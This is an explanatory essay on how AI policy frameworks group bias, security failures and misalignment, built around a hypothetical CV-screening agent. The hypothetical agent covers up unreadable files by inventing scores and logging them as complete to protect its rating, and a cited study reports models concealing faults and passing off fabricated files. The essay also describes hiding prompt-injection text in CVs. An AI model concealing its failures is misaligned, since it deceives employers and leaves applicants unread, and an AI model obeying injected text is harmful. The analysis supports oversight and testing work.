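# How AI policy frameworks group bias, security and misalignment, and what gets regulated as a result

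## Bias, security failures and misalignment: what each is and how it is tested

AI policy frameworks are the statutes, official guidance, technical standards and voluntary codes that set out what governments expect of artificial intelligence. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, the Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and a United Nations General Assembly resolution on "trustworthy" AI. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, these frameworks are meant to protect rights, safety, democracy and the environment, among other things. Many of them group failures that have little in common under one broad heading, such as "trustworthy", "safe" or "responsible" AI. A system may treat one group of people worse than another, an outsider may break into it or trick it, or it may pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

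Grouping bias, security failures and misalignment under one heading may not change what gets regulated, since a careful legislator can still write a separate duty for each. But companies often use tests to show that they meet a duty, and a good result proves far more in some of these tests than in others. One worry is therefore that a company ordered to make its system "trustworthy" will produce fairness statistics and security scans, which are fairly easy to obtain, and neglect the risk that people lose control of advanced systems. Other critics object that talk of losing control draws attention away from discrimination that people already suffer. Judging either complaint requires knowing what the three failures are and what a test for each can establish.

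### One hiring agent, three failures

An employer might use an AI agent to do the first screening of job applications. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can open files, run software and work through many steps without a person directing each one. The agent would read and score every CV, then either pass the applicant on to a recruiter or send a rejection. The employer would rate the agent by how many applications it completes without a recorded error. Software that screens applicants is already widely used. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a June 2026 ruling in which a federal judge in California let class-action claims proceed against Workday, a maker of hiring software, over alleged discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

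Suppose three things go wrong with the agent. First, it ranks applicants from one group lower because it learned from a record of past hires in which that group was rare. This is bias, which means unfair or unlawful systematic differences in how an AI system treats groups of people or performs for them.

Then an applicant adds a line of white text on a white background to their CV, telling the model to give the CV the top score. A recruiter cannot see the line, but the software that extracts text from the file passes it to the model with everything else. This is a security failure, meaning harm that arises because an outsider attacks, manipulates or steals an AI system. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection.

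Finally, some CVs will not open. The agent makes up plausible scores for them and logs the applications as complete instead of reporting the fault, and this keeps its own rating high. This is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or follows tendencies that its developers and users did not intend.

| | Cause | Who bears the harm | What repairs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | Training data, or a design choice such as a selection criterion | Applicants in the lower-ranked group | Different data, a different criterion or cut-off |
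| Security failure | An adversary outside the system | The employer, and honest applicants who lose a place to the cheat | Keeping applicants' text apart from the agent's instructions; detecting hidden text |
| Misalignment | Goals or tendencies that the system learned in training | The employer who relies on a false record, and applicants whose CVs nobody read | Changing what training rewards; checking the agent's reports against its logs |

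Bias, security failures and misalignment can each occur alone. If the employer tells the agent to mark down gaps in employment, and it complies, many parents who took time off will lose out to people who did not. The agent could resist hidden text and log its actions accurately, and still be biased. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes the general point from the standpoint of safety engineering: a system that does what its makers intended can still be unsafe, because the intent itself can lead to harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws a simpler division between failures without malice, including software bugs and misaligned objectives, and deliberate attacks. Bias would presumably fall in the first group with misalignment. That grouping makes sense as a way to sort failures by intention, but it is not much help to a regulator, who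 would want a different repair for each.

The failures sometimes overlap. A hidden instruction can tell the agent to reject everyone from a certain group, so that an attack causes the bias. A bias can also be a tendency that the agent learned in training and nobody intended, which would make it a case of misalignment as well.

### Testing for bias

The most familiar bias test in American employment law compares the rates at which different groups are selected. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the hiring agent advances 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, well below the 0.80 threshold.

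This is a rule of thumb that ignores how many people applied. If 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 5 of 10 from the other got through, the ratio is again 0.60, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. With 60 of 200 and 100 of 200, it would do so less than once in ten thousand. Statistical tests such as Fisher's exact test, which gives the 65% figure, account for the number of applicants, but Raghavan and Kim (2026) argue that they share other limits with the four-fifths rule. Courts use them to review an existing hiring practice and decide whether it deserves further scrutiny. A developer who adopts the same test as a fairness metric uses it as a target for the model to meet. If developers tune a model until its ratio reaches 0.80, that ratio gives an auditor less information than it would have without the tuning.

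The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ. The two groups may have had different qualifications, and US law lets an employer defend a procedure as job-related and necessary to the business. To isolate the effect of group membership, researchers send out pairs of applications that differ only in the name. Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models this way, using 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real US job postings. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to giving a candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, favoured candidates with distinctively White names by 2.12 percentage points. It said "yes" to only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named candidate in 443. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Most of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the rest showed no significant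 gap.

A paired test and the four-fifths rule can give opposite results for the same system. If about half of all candidates get a "yes", a gap of 2.12 percentage points means a ratio of roughly 0.96, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold, even though the paired test shows beyond reasonable doubt that the name made a difference. When callbacks are rare, a small gap can fail the rule. In an older field experiment that Gao and colleagues describe, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black-sounding names and 9.7% of those with White-sounding names. The gap was only 3.2 points, but the ratio was 0.67, below the threshold.

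Bias test results also depend on how the test is set up. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) presented models with equally qualified candidates side by side. For software engineering jobs, models that could decline to choose selected White applicants more often than Black applicants, which did not match the results when the models had to pick someone. A bias test needs few resources and can be very precise, but that precision applies only to the model, job and instructions tested.

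The four-fifths rule may not last. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the agency projected a final decision for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Liability for unintended discrimination would survive because it is in the statute, but employers would lose a familiar benchmark. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), written by lawyers, advises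 employers to keep comparing selection rates anyway, particularly where AI tools affect who advances.

### Testing for security failures

To test security, testers have to attack the system. They might take 400 CVs that the agent should reject, hide an instruction in each, and run them through the agent. If the agent accepts 12 that it would otherwise have rejected, the attack success rate is 12 / 400 = 3%.

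*ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack with nine ways of hiding text in a CV, counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome. That is sensible for an employer, who cares about wrong decisions, but the success rate does not measure how many attacks were attempted, so both figures are needed.

There is now good evidence on how often applicants attempt prompt injection. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting software company hireEZ for text that a machine would extract but a human reader would not see. They found hidden injections in about 1% of the CVs. More than 90% of these contained no instructions, only extra material, such as lists of skills, for the software to find. If a firm received 10,000 applications at that rate,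 about 100 would contain hidden text, and a 3% success rate would mean about three wrong decisions.

A 3% attack success rate is perhaps tolerable for a hiring agent, but it does not mean the same as a 3% defect rate in a factory. With sampling error, the true rate for these 400 attacks is probably between about 1.7% and 5.2%. The larger uncertainty is that attackers do not choose their attacks at random. Once somebody learns which 12 worked, other applicants will copy those and drop the rest. Even an applicant who learns nothing and keeps reapplying with new variants would have a 78% chance of at least one success in 50 tries (1 − 0.97^50), provided each try is independent. A security result therefore covers only the attacks the testers thought of, and it becomes less informative as people invent new ones.

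A security failure is also relative to somebody's policy. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains that, in computing, a security policy divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a breach is any entry into an unauthorised state. The employer's policy might be that nothing in a CV may alter the agent's instructions, in which case an agent that ranks women lower on its own does not breach it.

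### Testing for misalignment

To test for misalignment, testers have to create an opportunity for it and watch what the system does. For example, they could plant CV files that will not open and see whether the hiring agent reports the fault or invents a score. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same experiment in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*. They wrote 200 tasks, such as answering a question from an attached document, and then disabled the file-reading tool, supplied an irrelevant file, or asked for a download that did not exist. The instructions were harmless and nobody attacked the system. With the file-reading tool broken, the 11 models failed to report the fault in between 27.5% (GPT-4.1) and 97.5% (Kimi-k2) of cases. Some models created a file of their own and passed it off as the download. Instructing the agents not to behave this way brought only limited improvement.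 The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the same method can be used to test them.

One can argue about whether an agent that does this is pursuing a goal. Guo and colleagues sidestep the issue. They compare the agent's final report R with the full record of its actions τ, given the user's goal g, and count deception whenever

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

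where Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In words, the report indicates success and the record shows failure. *DecepEval* (2026), another benchmark for deceptive agents, has a narrower definition, under which the behaviour must be goal-directed and serve the agent's objectives. An agent that guesses out of something like confusion would count as deceptive for Guo and colleagues and perhaps not for *DecepEval*. For the employer the difference is slight, because misalignment covers unintended tendencies as well as unintended goals, and the log is false in both cases.

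Now suppose that a better agent goes through 1,000 such trials and reports the fault every time. Its failure rate need not be zero. If the true rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If 1,000 trials produce no failures, testers can give 0.3% as an upper 95% bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. At a rate of 0.3%, an employer with 10,000 unreadable files a year could still get up to about 30 invented scores.

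All this holds only if the agent behaves in use as it does in tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research assessment backed by more than 30 countries, finds that pre-release evaluations often fail to predict real-world behaviour, and that developers cannot give robust, quantified assurance that a system will not behave harmfully. Running more trials would not expose an agent that could tell planted files from real ones and reported faults only in the planted ones.

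Bias and security tests rest on a similar assumption, but an employer has better ways to check it in those cases. Selection rates are in the employer's own files, and anyone with access can recompute them every month. Hidden text stays in the CV, where a later search can find it. An agent that conceals its errors, however, corrupts the records an auditor would use, so the auditor needs a separate log that the agent cannot edit.

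### Misalignment and loss of control

Policy texts often mention misalignment and loss of control together, but they are different. Misalignment is a property of an AI system, while loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the system. The hiring agent is misaligned, but the employer has not lost control of it, because switching it off takes only a minute once the employer notices the problem.

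People can also lose control of an aligned system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, name two possible triggers, misalignment and what they call pure malfunctions, and they expect malfunctions to continue even if researchers fully solve alignment. In their account, either trigger leads to loss of control only if the system also has, or can get, sufficient capabilities, resources and permissions to do serious damage. Much of their advice therefore concerns what a system is allowed to access, and would apply whatever its goals.

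Official definitions of loss of control differ. Stix and colleagues found that the International AI Safety Report defines it as a situation in which people have no clear path to regaining control, while the EU code of practice, a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models, does not necessarily treat it as irreversible. A US bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal covers much milder events. Its definition lists alternatives, one of which is that a system "pursues goals that are different from those intended" by its designers or operators. Read literally, this definition would include the hiring agent's invented scores, although the list ends with the words "harmful to humanity", and it is unclear whether they restrict the whole list or only the last item. Stix and colleagues would call the hiring case at most a "deviation", their term for events that do some harm but are relatively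 easy to contain. They reserve "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can stop only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent catastrophe, such as human extinction.

### Listing, naming and substituting

A policy text can combine bias, security failures and misalignment in three ways, some riskier than others. The first is grouping, which means listing them together, as in a clause requiring an AI system to be fair, secure and under human control. Grouping does not confuse the three problems, because a regulator can still write a separate duty and test for each.

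A policy framework can use one word, usually "safety", for bias, security failures and misalignment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* points out that some AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing accidents, while others use it to mean alignment with human values. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, people in technical and policy circles also frequently use "safety" and "security" interchangeably. If a discrimination lawyer, a penetration tester and an alignment researcher were all told that "the hiring agent must be safe", each would test something different. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it uses one term both for a system with an unintended goal and for a system that nobody can shut down.

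Or it can accept evidence about one failure as evidence about another. An auditor might certify the hiring agent as trustworthy because 97% of hidden-text attacks failed, even though nobody had computed the ratio of 0.60 or planted an unreadable file. *The Conscience Fallacy* objects to this kind of inference, arguing that a security mechanism contributes to safety but does not establish it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay raises a related objection to testing AI models alone. Such tests may show that one component has become less hazardous, but the harm to people depends on how that component works with the staff and procedures around it. The essay also cites critics who think that evaluations under current frameworks leave the public with a worse understanding of AI risks, an effect they call "safetywashing".

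Using one word for bias, security failures and misalignment conflates them, and makes it easier to conflate the evidence too, by treating a test for one as evidence about the others. If an audit form has a single box marked "safe", the auditor can tick it based on whichever test the company ran, even if that test covered only one of the three.

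## How national principles group the three failures

Whether an auditor's form has one box for bias, security and misalignment or a separate box for each depends largely on the principles behind the form. Governments have published such principles since at least 2019, and they group these failures quite differently. Seven official texts from the EU, India, the US and the UK all cover bias and security in some way, but only two use words that plainly refer to misalignment or loss of control.

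The European Commission's expert group on AI published the oldest of the seven, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, in April 2019. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a set of principles, *Responsible AI*, in 2021. In early 2023, NIST published the US Risk Management Framework, which sets out its principles in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, and the UK Government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In mid-2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, and the EU adopted the AI Act, whose Recital 110 describes the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The Government of India published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. Only the AI Act is binding law, and its recitals explain the law without creating duties.

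### Bias has a heading of its own

Each of these lists has at least one separate item for unfair treatment of groups. The EU experts called theirs "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". NITI Aayog has two. Its principle of equality requires AI systems to treat people alike if their relevant circumstances are the same. Its principle of inclusivity and non-discrimination bars AI systems from denying a qualified person an opportunity because of that person's identity, and from deepening historic divisions of religion, race, caste or sex. The hiring agent that ranks one group lower would probably breach both.

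The headings tend to cover more than bias. In the UK, "fairness" also means that AI should not undermine the legal rights of organisations or create unfair market outcomes, and the government expects regulators to interpret it through equality, data protection, consumer and competition law. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, and human-cognitive bias affects how people read a system's output. NIST adds that a system with balanced predictions may still be unfair, for instance if people with disabilities cannot use it. A company that reports only a selection ratio has addressed a small part of what NIST describes. That description may change, because a notice on NIST's website announces a revision of the framework. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy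 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision will remove references to fairness and bias.

The UK white paper has its own hiring example, in which a fictional company, "Good AI Recruitment Limited", uses AI to shortlist candidates from their application forms and several regulators write joint guidance for it. The guidance could cover fairness, transparency and the right to contest a decision, and could suggest ways to detect and reduce bias. The example does not mention the principle of safety, security and robustness. A recruiter who followed such guidance would compute selection rates and give rejected candidates a way to complain, but might never plant an unreadable CV among the applications or search them for white text. This is only one example, and the other principles would still apply to recruiters, but it suggests that the Government was thinking mainly of discrimination when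 it considered how a hiring tool could go wrong.

### Two meanings of "security"

NIST's heading "secure and resilient" fits the hidden-text attack on the hiring agent well. NIST's examples under it are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model err, tampering with training data, and the theft of models or data. In each case, an outsider acts against the AI system.

Other drafters also use "security" for harm that people do with AI. The UK white paper's illustrative risks include hackers using language models to run phishing campaigns. In its principles, the same word refers to threats against AI systems themselves, and the Government points to advice from the National Cyber Security Centre on protecting machine learning models. Protecting a system from attack takes different work from preventing its misuse. For example, an employer can shield the hiring agent from applicants' hidden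 text without making it any less likely to write a phishing email when asked.

The Indian guidelines split security risks between two categories whose labels are a little misleading. "National security" covers disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons. "Malicious uses" includes deepfakes and attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs, so prompt injection would also belong there.

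NITI Aayog's "privacy and security" principle is narrower than the analysis that led to it. In one example from the analysis, researchers added a little noise to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier went from 57.7% confidence that it showed a panda to 99.3% confidence that it showed a gibbon. But the principle covers only the data that developers use to train a system, and who has access to it. An attacker can submit a doctored photograph, or a CV with white text, without access to the training data. NITI Aayog's own example therefore falls outside its security principle, and would have to come under "safety and reliability".

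The UK Government went furthest in combining security with other concerns. According to JD Supra's *The UK's New AI Proposals*, a note for lawyers, the white paper combined or refined the six principles of a 2022 policy paper into five. One of the 2022 principles was that AI be used safely, and another was that it be technically secure and function as designed. The white paper puts both under "safety, security and robustness", on the grounds that the concepts have "significant overlap".

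A footnote illustrates the overlap with cars and home appliances, which poor digital security can make dangerous. But a secure agent can still report falsely. The EU experts also put security under a wider heading, "technical robustness and safety", but gave resilience to attack its own subheading, separate from accuracy, reliability and fallback plans. This connects the parts without suggesting that they are interchangeable.

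### Misalignment without the name

The British, American and Indian principles address unintended behaviour mostly through the word "intended". The UK Government wants systems to function reliably as intended. NITI Aayog asks for the same, and for monitoring throughout a system's life to ensure that it meets the desired goals. NIST's practical approaches to safety include the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality".

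These phrases would cover the hiring case, since no employer intends an agent to invent scores, but they would also cover a program that crashes. A company can argue that its system functions as intended by measuring its accuracy on ordinary CVs, without giving it an opportunity to deceive anyone. The wording includes misalignment, but a reader who had never heard of misalignment would have no reason to test for it.

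NIST's headings also make it hard to match the problem with a remedy. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A false log of job applications does not directly endanger any of these, so it would presumably belong under "valid and reliable", the heading that deals with accuracy. Under that heading, NIST mentions human intervention for cases in which the system cannot detect or correct its errors, but the hiring agent detected the unreadable files and concealed them.

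The UK white paper comes closest to describing misalignment in its "accountability and governance" principle. The Government justifies the principle by saying that AI systems can decide how to achieve a goal in ways that nobody programmed or foresaw. It responds by making clear which people and companies are responsible. NITI Aayog's discussion of accountability also covers systems that went wrong. One was the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Another was a trading system that lost a Hong Kong investor more than $20 million in one day. In both cases, NITI Aayog's main concern is how hard it was to establish who was liable.

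Neither system needed a goal of its own for these things to happen, and they look more like malfunctions. The choice of heading still has consequences. NITI Aayog notes that developers have less incentive to be careful without clear liability. But liability mostly takes effect after the harm, and it works badly if the harm is so large that no company could pay for it.

The EU experts' first requirement, "human agency and oversight", calls for people who can supervise a system and override it. The checklist that came with their guidelines included a question on whether developers had a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. Such a procedure is a precaution against loss of control, whatever the cause.

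Some drafters limited their scope instead. NITI Aayog considered only "narrow AI", meaning systems that solve specific problems, and set aside the wider implications of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. That limit was understandable in 2021, but it does little to settle where misalignment belongs, because the hiring agent does one narrow job and is still misaligned.

NIST's generative AI profile has a list of twelve risks:

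- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false output that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation
- human–AI configuration
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
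- value chain and component integration

NIST's profile has items for bias and security but none for misalignment or loss of control. The public draft of April 2024 mentioned misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under "human–AI configuration". In the final version, that heading covers people who trust a system too much, distrust it without reason or become emotionally attached to it. NIST said it was limiting the profile to risks with existing evidence and leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

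That standard was reasonable, but applying it now gives a different result. More than a year after the profile came out, Guo and colleagues reported evidence of agents hiding faults. Under the twelve headings, an auditor who found the hiring agent's invented scores would most likely record them as confabulation. The employer would then look for a more accurate model, even though the problem was that the agent had covered up a fault.

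### Where the texts do name it

Recital 110 of the AI Act is the most explicit of the seven. It mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and separately the risk that models copy themselves or train other models. The same sentence lists offensive cyber capabilities and the ways models can give rise to harmful bias and discrimination. All of these come under the term "systemic risk", but each has its own clause, and the recital does not suggest that dealing with one would deal with the others. It also treats a model's fairness, security and level of autonomy as separate factors that affect the size of the risks.

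The Government of India's guidelines place the failures side by side even more plainly, in a list of six categories of risk: malicious uses, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and national security. In a separate passage, the guidelines attribute loss of control to systems that can evolve in ways that are hard to predict, and recommend that people be able to review and override AI outputs at critical points. They recognise that this will not always work. In high-speed algorithmic trading, a person is too slow to intervene, so the guidelines suggest circuit breakers, automated checks and limits within the system.

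Misalignment is only a small part of this broad understanding of loss of control. A trading program, for example, can crash a market while pursuing exactly the goal its owner gave it. Elsewhere the committee raises the possibility that advanced systems will create covert protocols with one another, which is closer to what alignment researchers worry about. The committee wants to "guide" developers towards systems that are fair, non-discriminatory and secure. Although it otherwise prefers voluntary measures, it wants to "require" human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control, especially in critical infrastructure.

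Yet officials leave out loss of control when they shorten the list. The overview near the front of the same document lists the other five categories: malicious use, algorithmic discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. The preface, by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, mentions deepfakes, misinformation, algorithmic biases and national security. In December 2025 the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), summarised the guidelines for the public and left out security too, giving bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as its examples of risk.

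The press office presented these only as examples, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to play down the rest. One of the seven principles, "People First", retains something of the idea because it includes human oversight. But many more people will read a press summary than a long policy document, and anyone who read only the summary would think India's guidelines are mainly about fairness.

Company policies show a similar gap, though it is easy to read too much into it. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) was an early attempt to put government and company lists of risks into a common scheme. The paper identified 314 kinds of risk through a line-by-line reading of eight government policies and 16 company policies, and arranged them under four headings. More than 10 of the 13 sets of company policies referred to each of the main security categories, but only six explicitly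 discussed the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, which the paper described as a potential gap.

The documents were mostly acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do, so they can prohibit writing malware but not misalignment in the company's own model. The researchers also left out the policies in which developers explain how they test for dangerous capabilities before release, where one would expect to find loss of control. The count is therefore better evidence about how companies regulate their users than about which risks they take seriously. The scheme also classifies autonomous operation under "operational misuses", together with legal and medical advice from unqualified sources, which implies that the customer is always at fault.

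### A scientific alternative

The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks by how the harm comes about, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability. Cyberattacks carried out with AI count as malicious use, while attacks on AI models come up mainly in the discussion of safeguards. The report's "systemic risks" are broad effects on society, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. The term means something quite different in the AI Act.

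Sorting harms by cause helps to show who needs to act. A malfunction gives the developer something to repair, whereas malicious use also calls for police work and limits on access. Sorting by cause is less helpful for choosing a test. The 2025 edition of the report classed both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, although comparing selection rates to test for bias has little in common with searching for concealed behaviour.

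The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no separate section on bias. The opposite happened in the Indian press summary, which kept bias and dropped loss of control. Critics who fear that talk of losing control displaces discrimination could fairly cite the missing section. The editors' narrower scope explains the omission, but a government that took its list of risks from the report alone would not find discrimination among the main headings.

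### Which texts conflate the failures

| Text | Bias | Security failure | Misalignment or loss of control | Is either named? | How the failures are combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Technical robustness and safety | Human agency and oversight | No | Listing, with security as a subheading |
| NITI Aayog, 2021 | Equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination | Privacy and security (training data only) | Safety and reliability | No | Listing |
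| NIST framework, 2023 | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Secure and resilient | Safe; valid and reliable | No | Listing |
| UK Government white paper, 2023 | Fairness | Safety, security and robustness | Safety, security and robustness; accountability and governance | Not in the principles | Listing for bias; one name for security and unintended behaviour |
| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | Harmful bias or homogenisation | Information security | No heading | No | Listing, with misalignment left out |
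| AI Act, Recital 110, 2024 | Harmful bias and discrimination | Model security; offensive cyber capabilities | Control and alignment with human intent | Both | Listing |
| Government of India guidelines, 2025 | Bias and discrimination | Malicious uses | Loss of control | Loss of control | Listing |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No section | Malicious use; safeguards | Malfunctions | Both | Listing by cause |

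Most of these texts only group the failures, but NIST also warns against letting success in one area make up for failure in another. It describes highly secure but unfair systems as undesirable, and calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". An auditor who certified the hiring agent on its security result alone would therefore have misread the framework.

The UK white paper is the only text that conflates two of the failures, though it does so mildly. It treats bias separately but puts security and unintended behaviour under one heading, on the stated grounds that they are alike. The Government suggests that regulators may require companies to test the "functioning, resilience and security" of a system. A careful regulator would ask for a separate result on each, but a busy one could accept a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, as evidence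 for the whole principle. The white paper does not tell regulators to do this, but it does not warn them against it as NIST's text does.

The white paper also mentions existential risk from artificial general intelligence, outside the principles. It appears as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk in a box about a proposed central team that would monitor risks across the economy. The UK Government soon gave the subject more prominence. The foreword to its February 2024 consultation response listed "societal harms, misuse risks, and autonomy risks" as separate concerns. Bias falls under societal harms, and loss of control falls under autonomy risks. The Government added this clearer division without changing the five principles.

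### Why drafters choose broad headings

The UK Government wanted principles that existing regulators could apply in their own fields, and argued that rigid definitions soon become outdated when a technology changes quickly. India's principles similarly had to work across sectors and be technology-neutral, according to a February 2026 explainer from the Press Information Bureau. A 2025 news report on their release was titled *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach*. Regulators of medicines and banks can both apply a principle such as "safety" without waiting for new legislation.

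The drawback is that each regulator may take the word to mean whatever it already regulates. When the white paper came out, an equality regulator and a data protection regulator were ready to deal with bias in hiring, but no regulator was obviously responsible for an AI system that pursues its own goals. The UK Government proposed the central team because many AI risks do not fit neatly into one regulator's remit and could go unaddressed.

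Older sources also shaped the headings. NITI Aayog derived its principles from the Indian Constitution, which guarantees equality before the law in Article 14 and forbids discrimination in Articles 15 and 16. This helps explain why bias received two principles. The Constitution has no comparable provision on machines with unintended goals. The 2025 guidelines adapted their seven principles from a list that a Reserve Bank of India committee had published for the financial sector three months earlier. Finance has long experience of unfair lending and unclear liability, but much less of AI systems that escape human direction. The guidelines cover loss of control in their new list of risks and keep the general shape of the borrowed principles.

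Broad wording also makes agreement easier. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that the UN General Assembly's resolution on trustworthy AI was unanimous, which would have been much harder to achieve with detailed definitions of bias or control. The UK Government built its principles on those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and NITI Aayog wanted its own to be compatible with international standards. Once many governments have accepted a set of headings, each has a reason to keep it.

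Bargaining can also remove proposals. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, described its negotiations in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He had helped draft "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including AI that people can no longer understand and control. By his account, industry representatives and other members who wanted a more positive vision insisted on dropping the term "red lines", and the group published a milder list of "critical concerns". Metzinger was disappointed, and other participants may remember the negotiations differently. But his account fits the published text, which deals with control through oversight and stop buttons and does not prohibit any kind of system.

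Agreement does not always produce vaguer language, however. In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including Britain, the US, India and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the EU's legislators carried those words over into Recital 110.

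## Which failures become legal duties, for whom and from when

Only the numbered articles of the AI Act create legal duties, so Recital 110's mention of alignment with human intent does not bind companies by itself. The duties on bias and on loss of control fall mostly on different firms and start on different dates. Makers of hiring or credit software will have to examine their data for bias from December 2027. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

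The US, the UK and India have no single law that covers both discrimination and catastrophe. American states deal with them in separate statutes, and the UK and India rely mostly on laws that predate today's AI systems.

### Who has to act in the EU

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software among high-risk AI uses, along with exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Suppose a software firm builds the hiring agent on a large AI company's model and sells the agent to an employer. In the Act's terms, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, the employer is its deployer, and the AI company is the provider of a general-purpose model.

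The AI company has extra duties if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 operations as the indicator that a model is general-purpose. Many models will therefore count as general-purpose without coming near the systemic-risk threshold.

One company can hold both roles. If the AI company sold its own hiring agent, it would have to meet the duties for high-risk systems as well as those for models. But most firms that make recruitment or credit software will never train a model on that scale, and most products from the largest model developers are not in a listed high-risk area.

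### What makers of high-risk systems must do

Four articles contain most of the duties on the three failures. In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, *Article 9* requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The software firm must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those that may arise from foreseeable misuse. It must also take account of what it learns from monitoring after the sale, and reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable. Before selling the agent, the firm must set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", then test the agent against them.

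Article 9 can cover misalignment, although it doesn't name it. The hiring agent invents scores during its intended use, and after the experiments by Guo and colleagues, a software firm could hardly call that unforeseeable. The firm could set a threshold of 0.3% for unreported faults, and would need about 1,000 trials without a failure to support it. It could instead set thresholds only for accuracy on ordinary CVs and argue that these suit the agent's purpose.

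Whether Article 9 applies also depends on the kind of harm. An applicant whose CV nobody read could argue that the agent affected her fundamental rights. An employer who relied on a false log would have a weaker case, because Article 9 does not cover lost money or wasted time.

*Article 10* requires the software firm to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The firm must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, and its data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. No article sets a numerical limit like the four-fifths rule, so a ratio of 0.60 would not in itself be a breach.

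This duty fits a firm that trains a model on its own records of past hires better than one that builds on someone else's model, where the bias may come from training data the firm has never seen. For systems developed without training a model, only the testing data have to meet the standard. It is unclear whether that exception covers a firm that only writes instructions for a rented model, and the answer may affect a good deal of hiring software.

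*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires a provider to design the system so that people can monitor it, notice anomalies, override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is unrelated to bias between groups. These precautions against loss of control work poorly against concealment. For example, if the agent logs every unreadable CV as complete, a recruiter has no reason to press the stop button.

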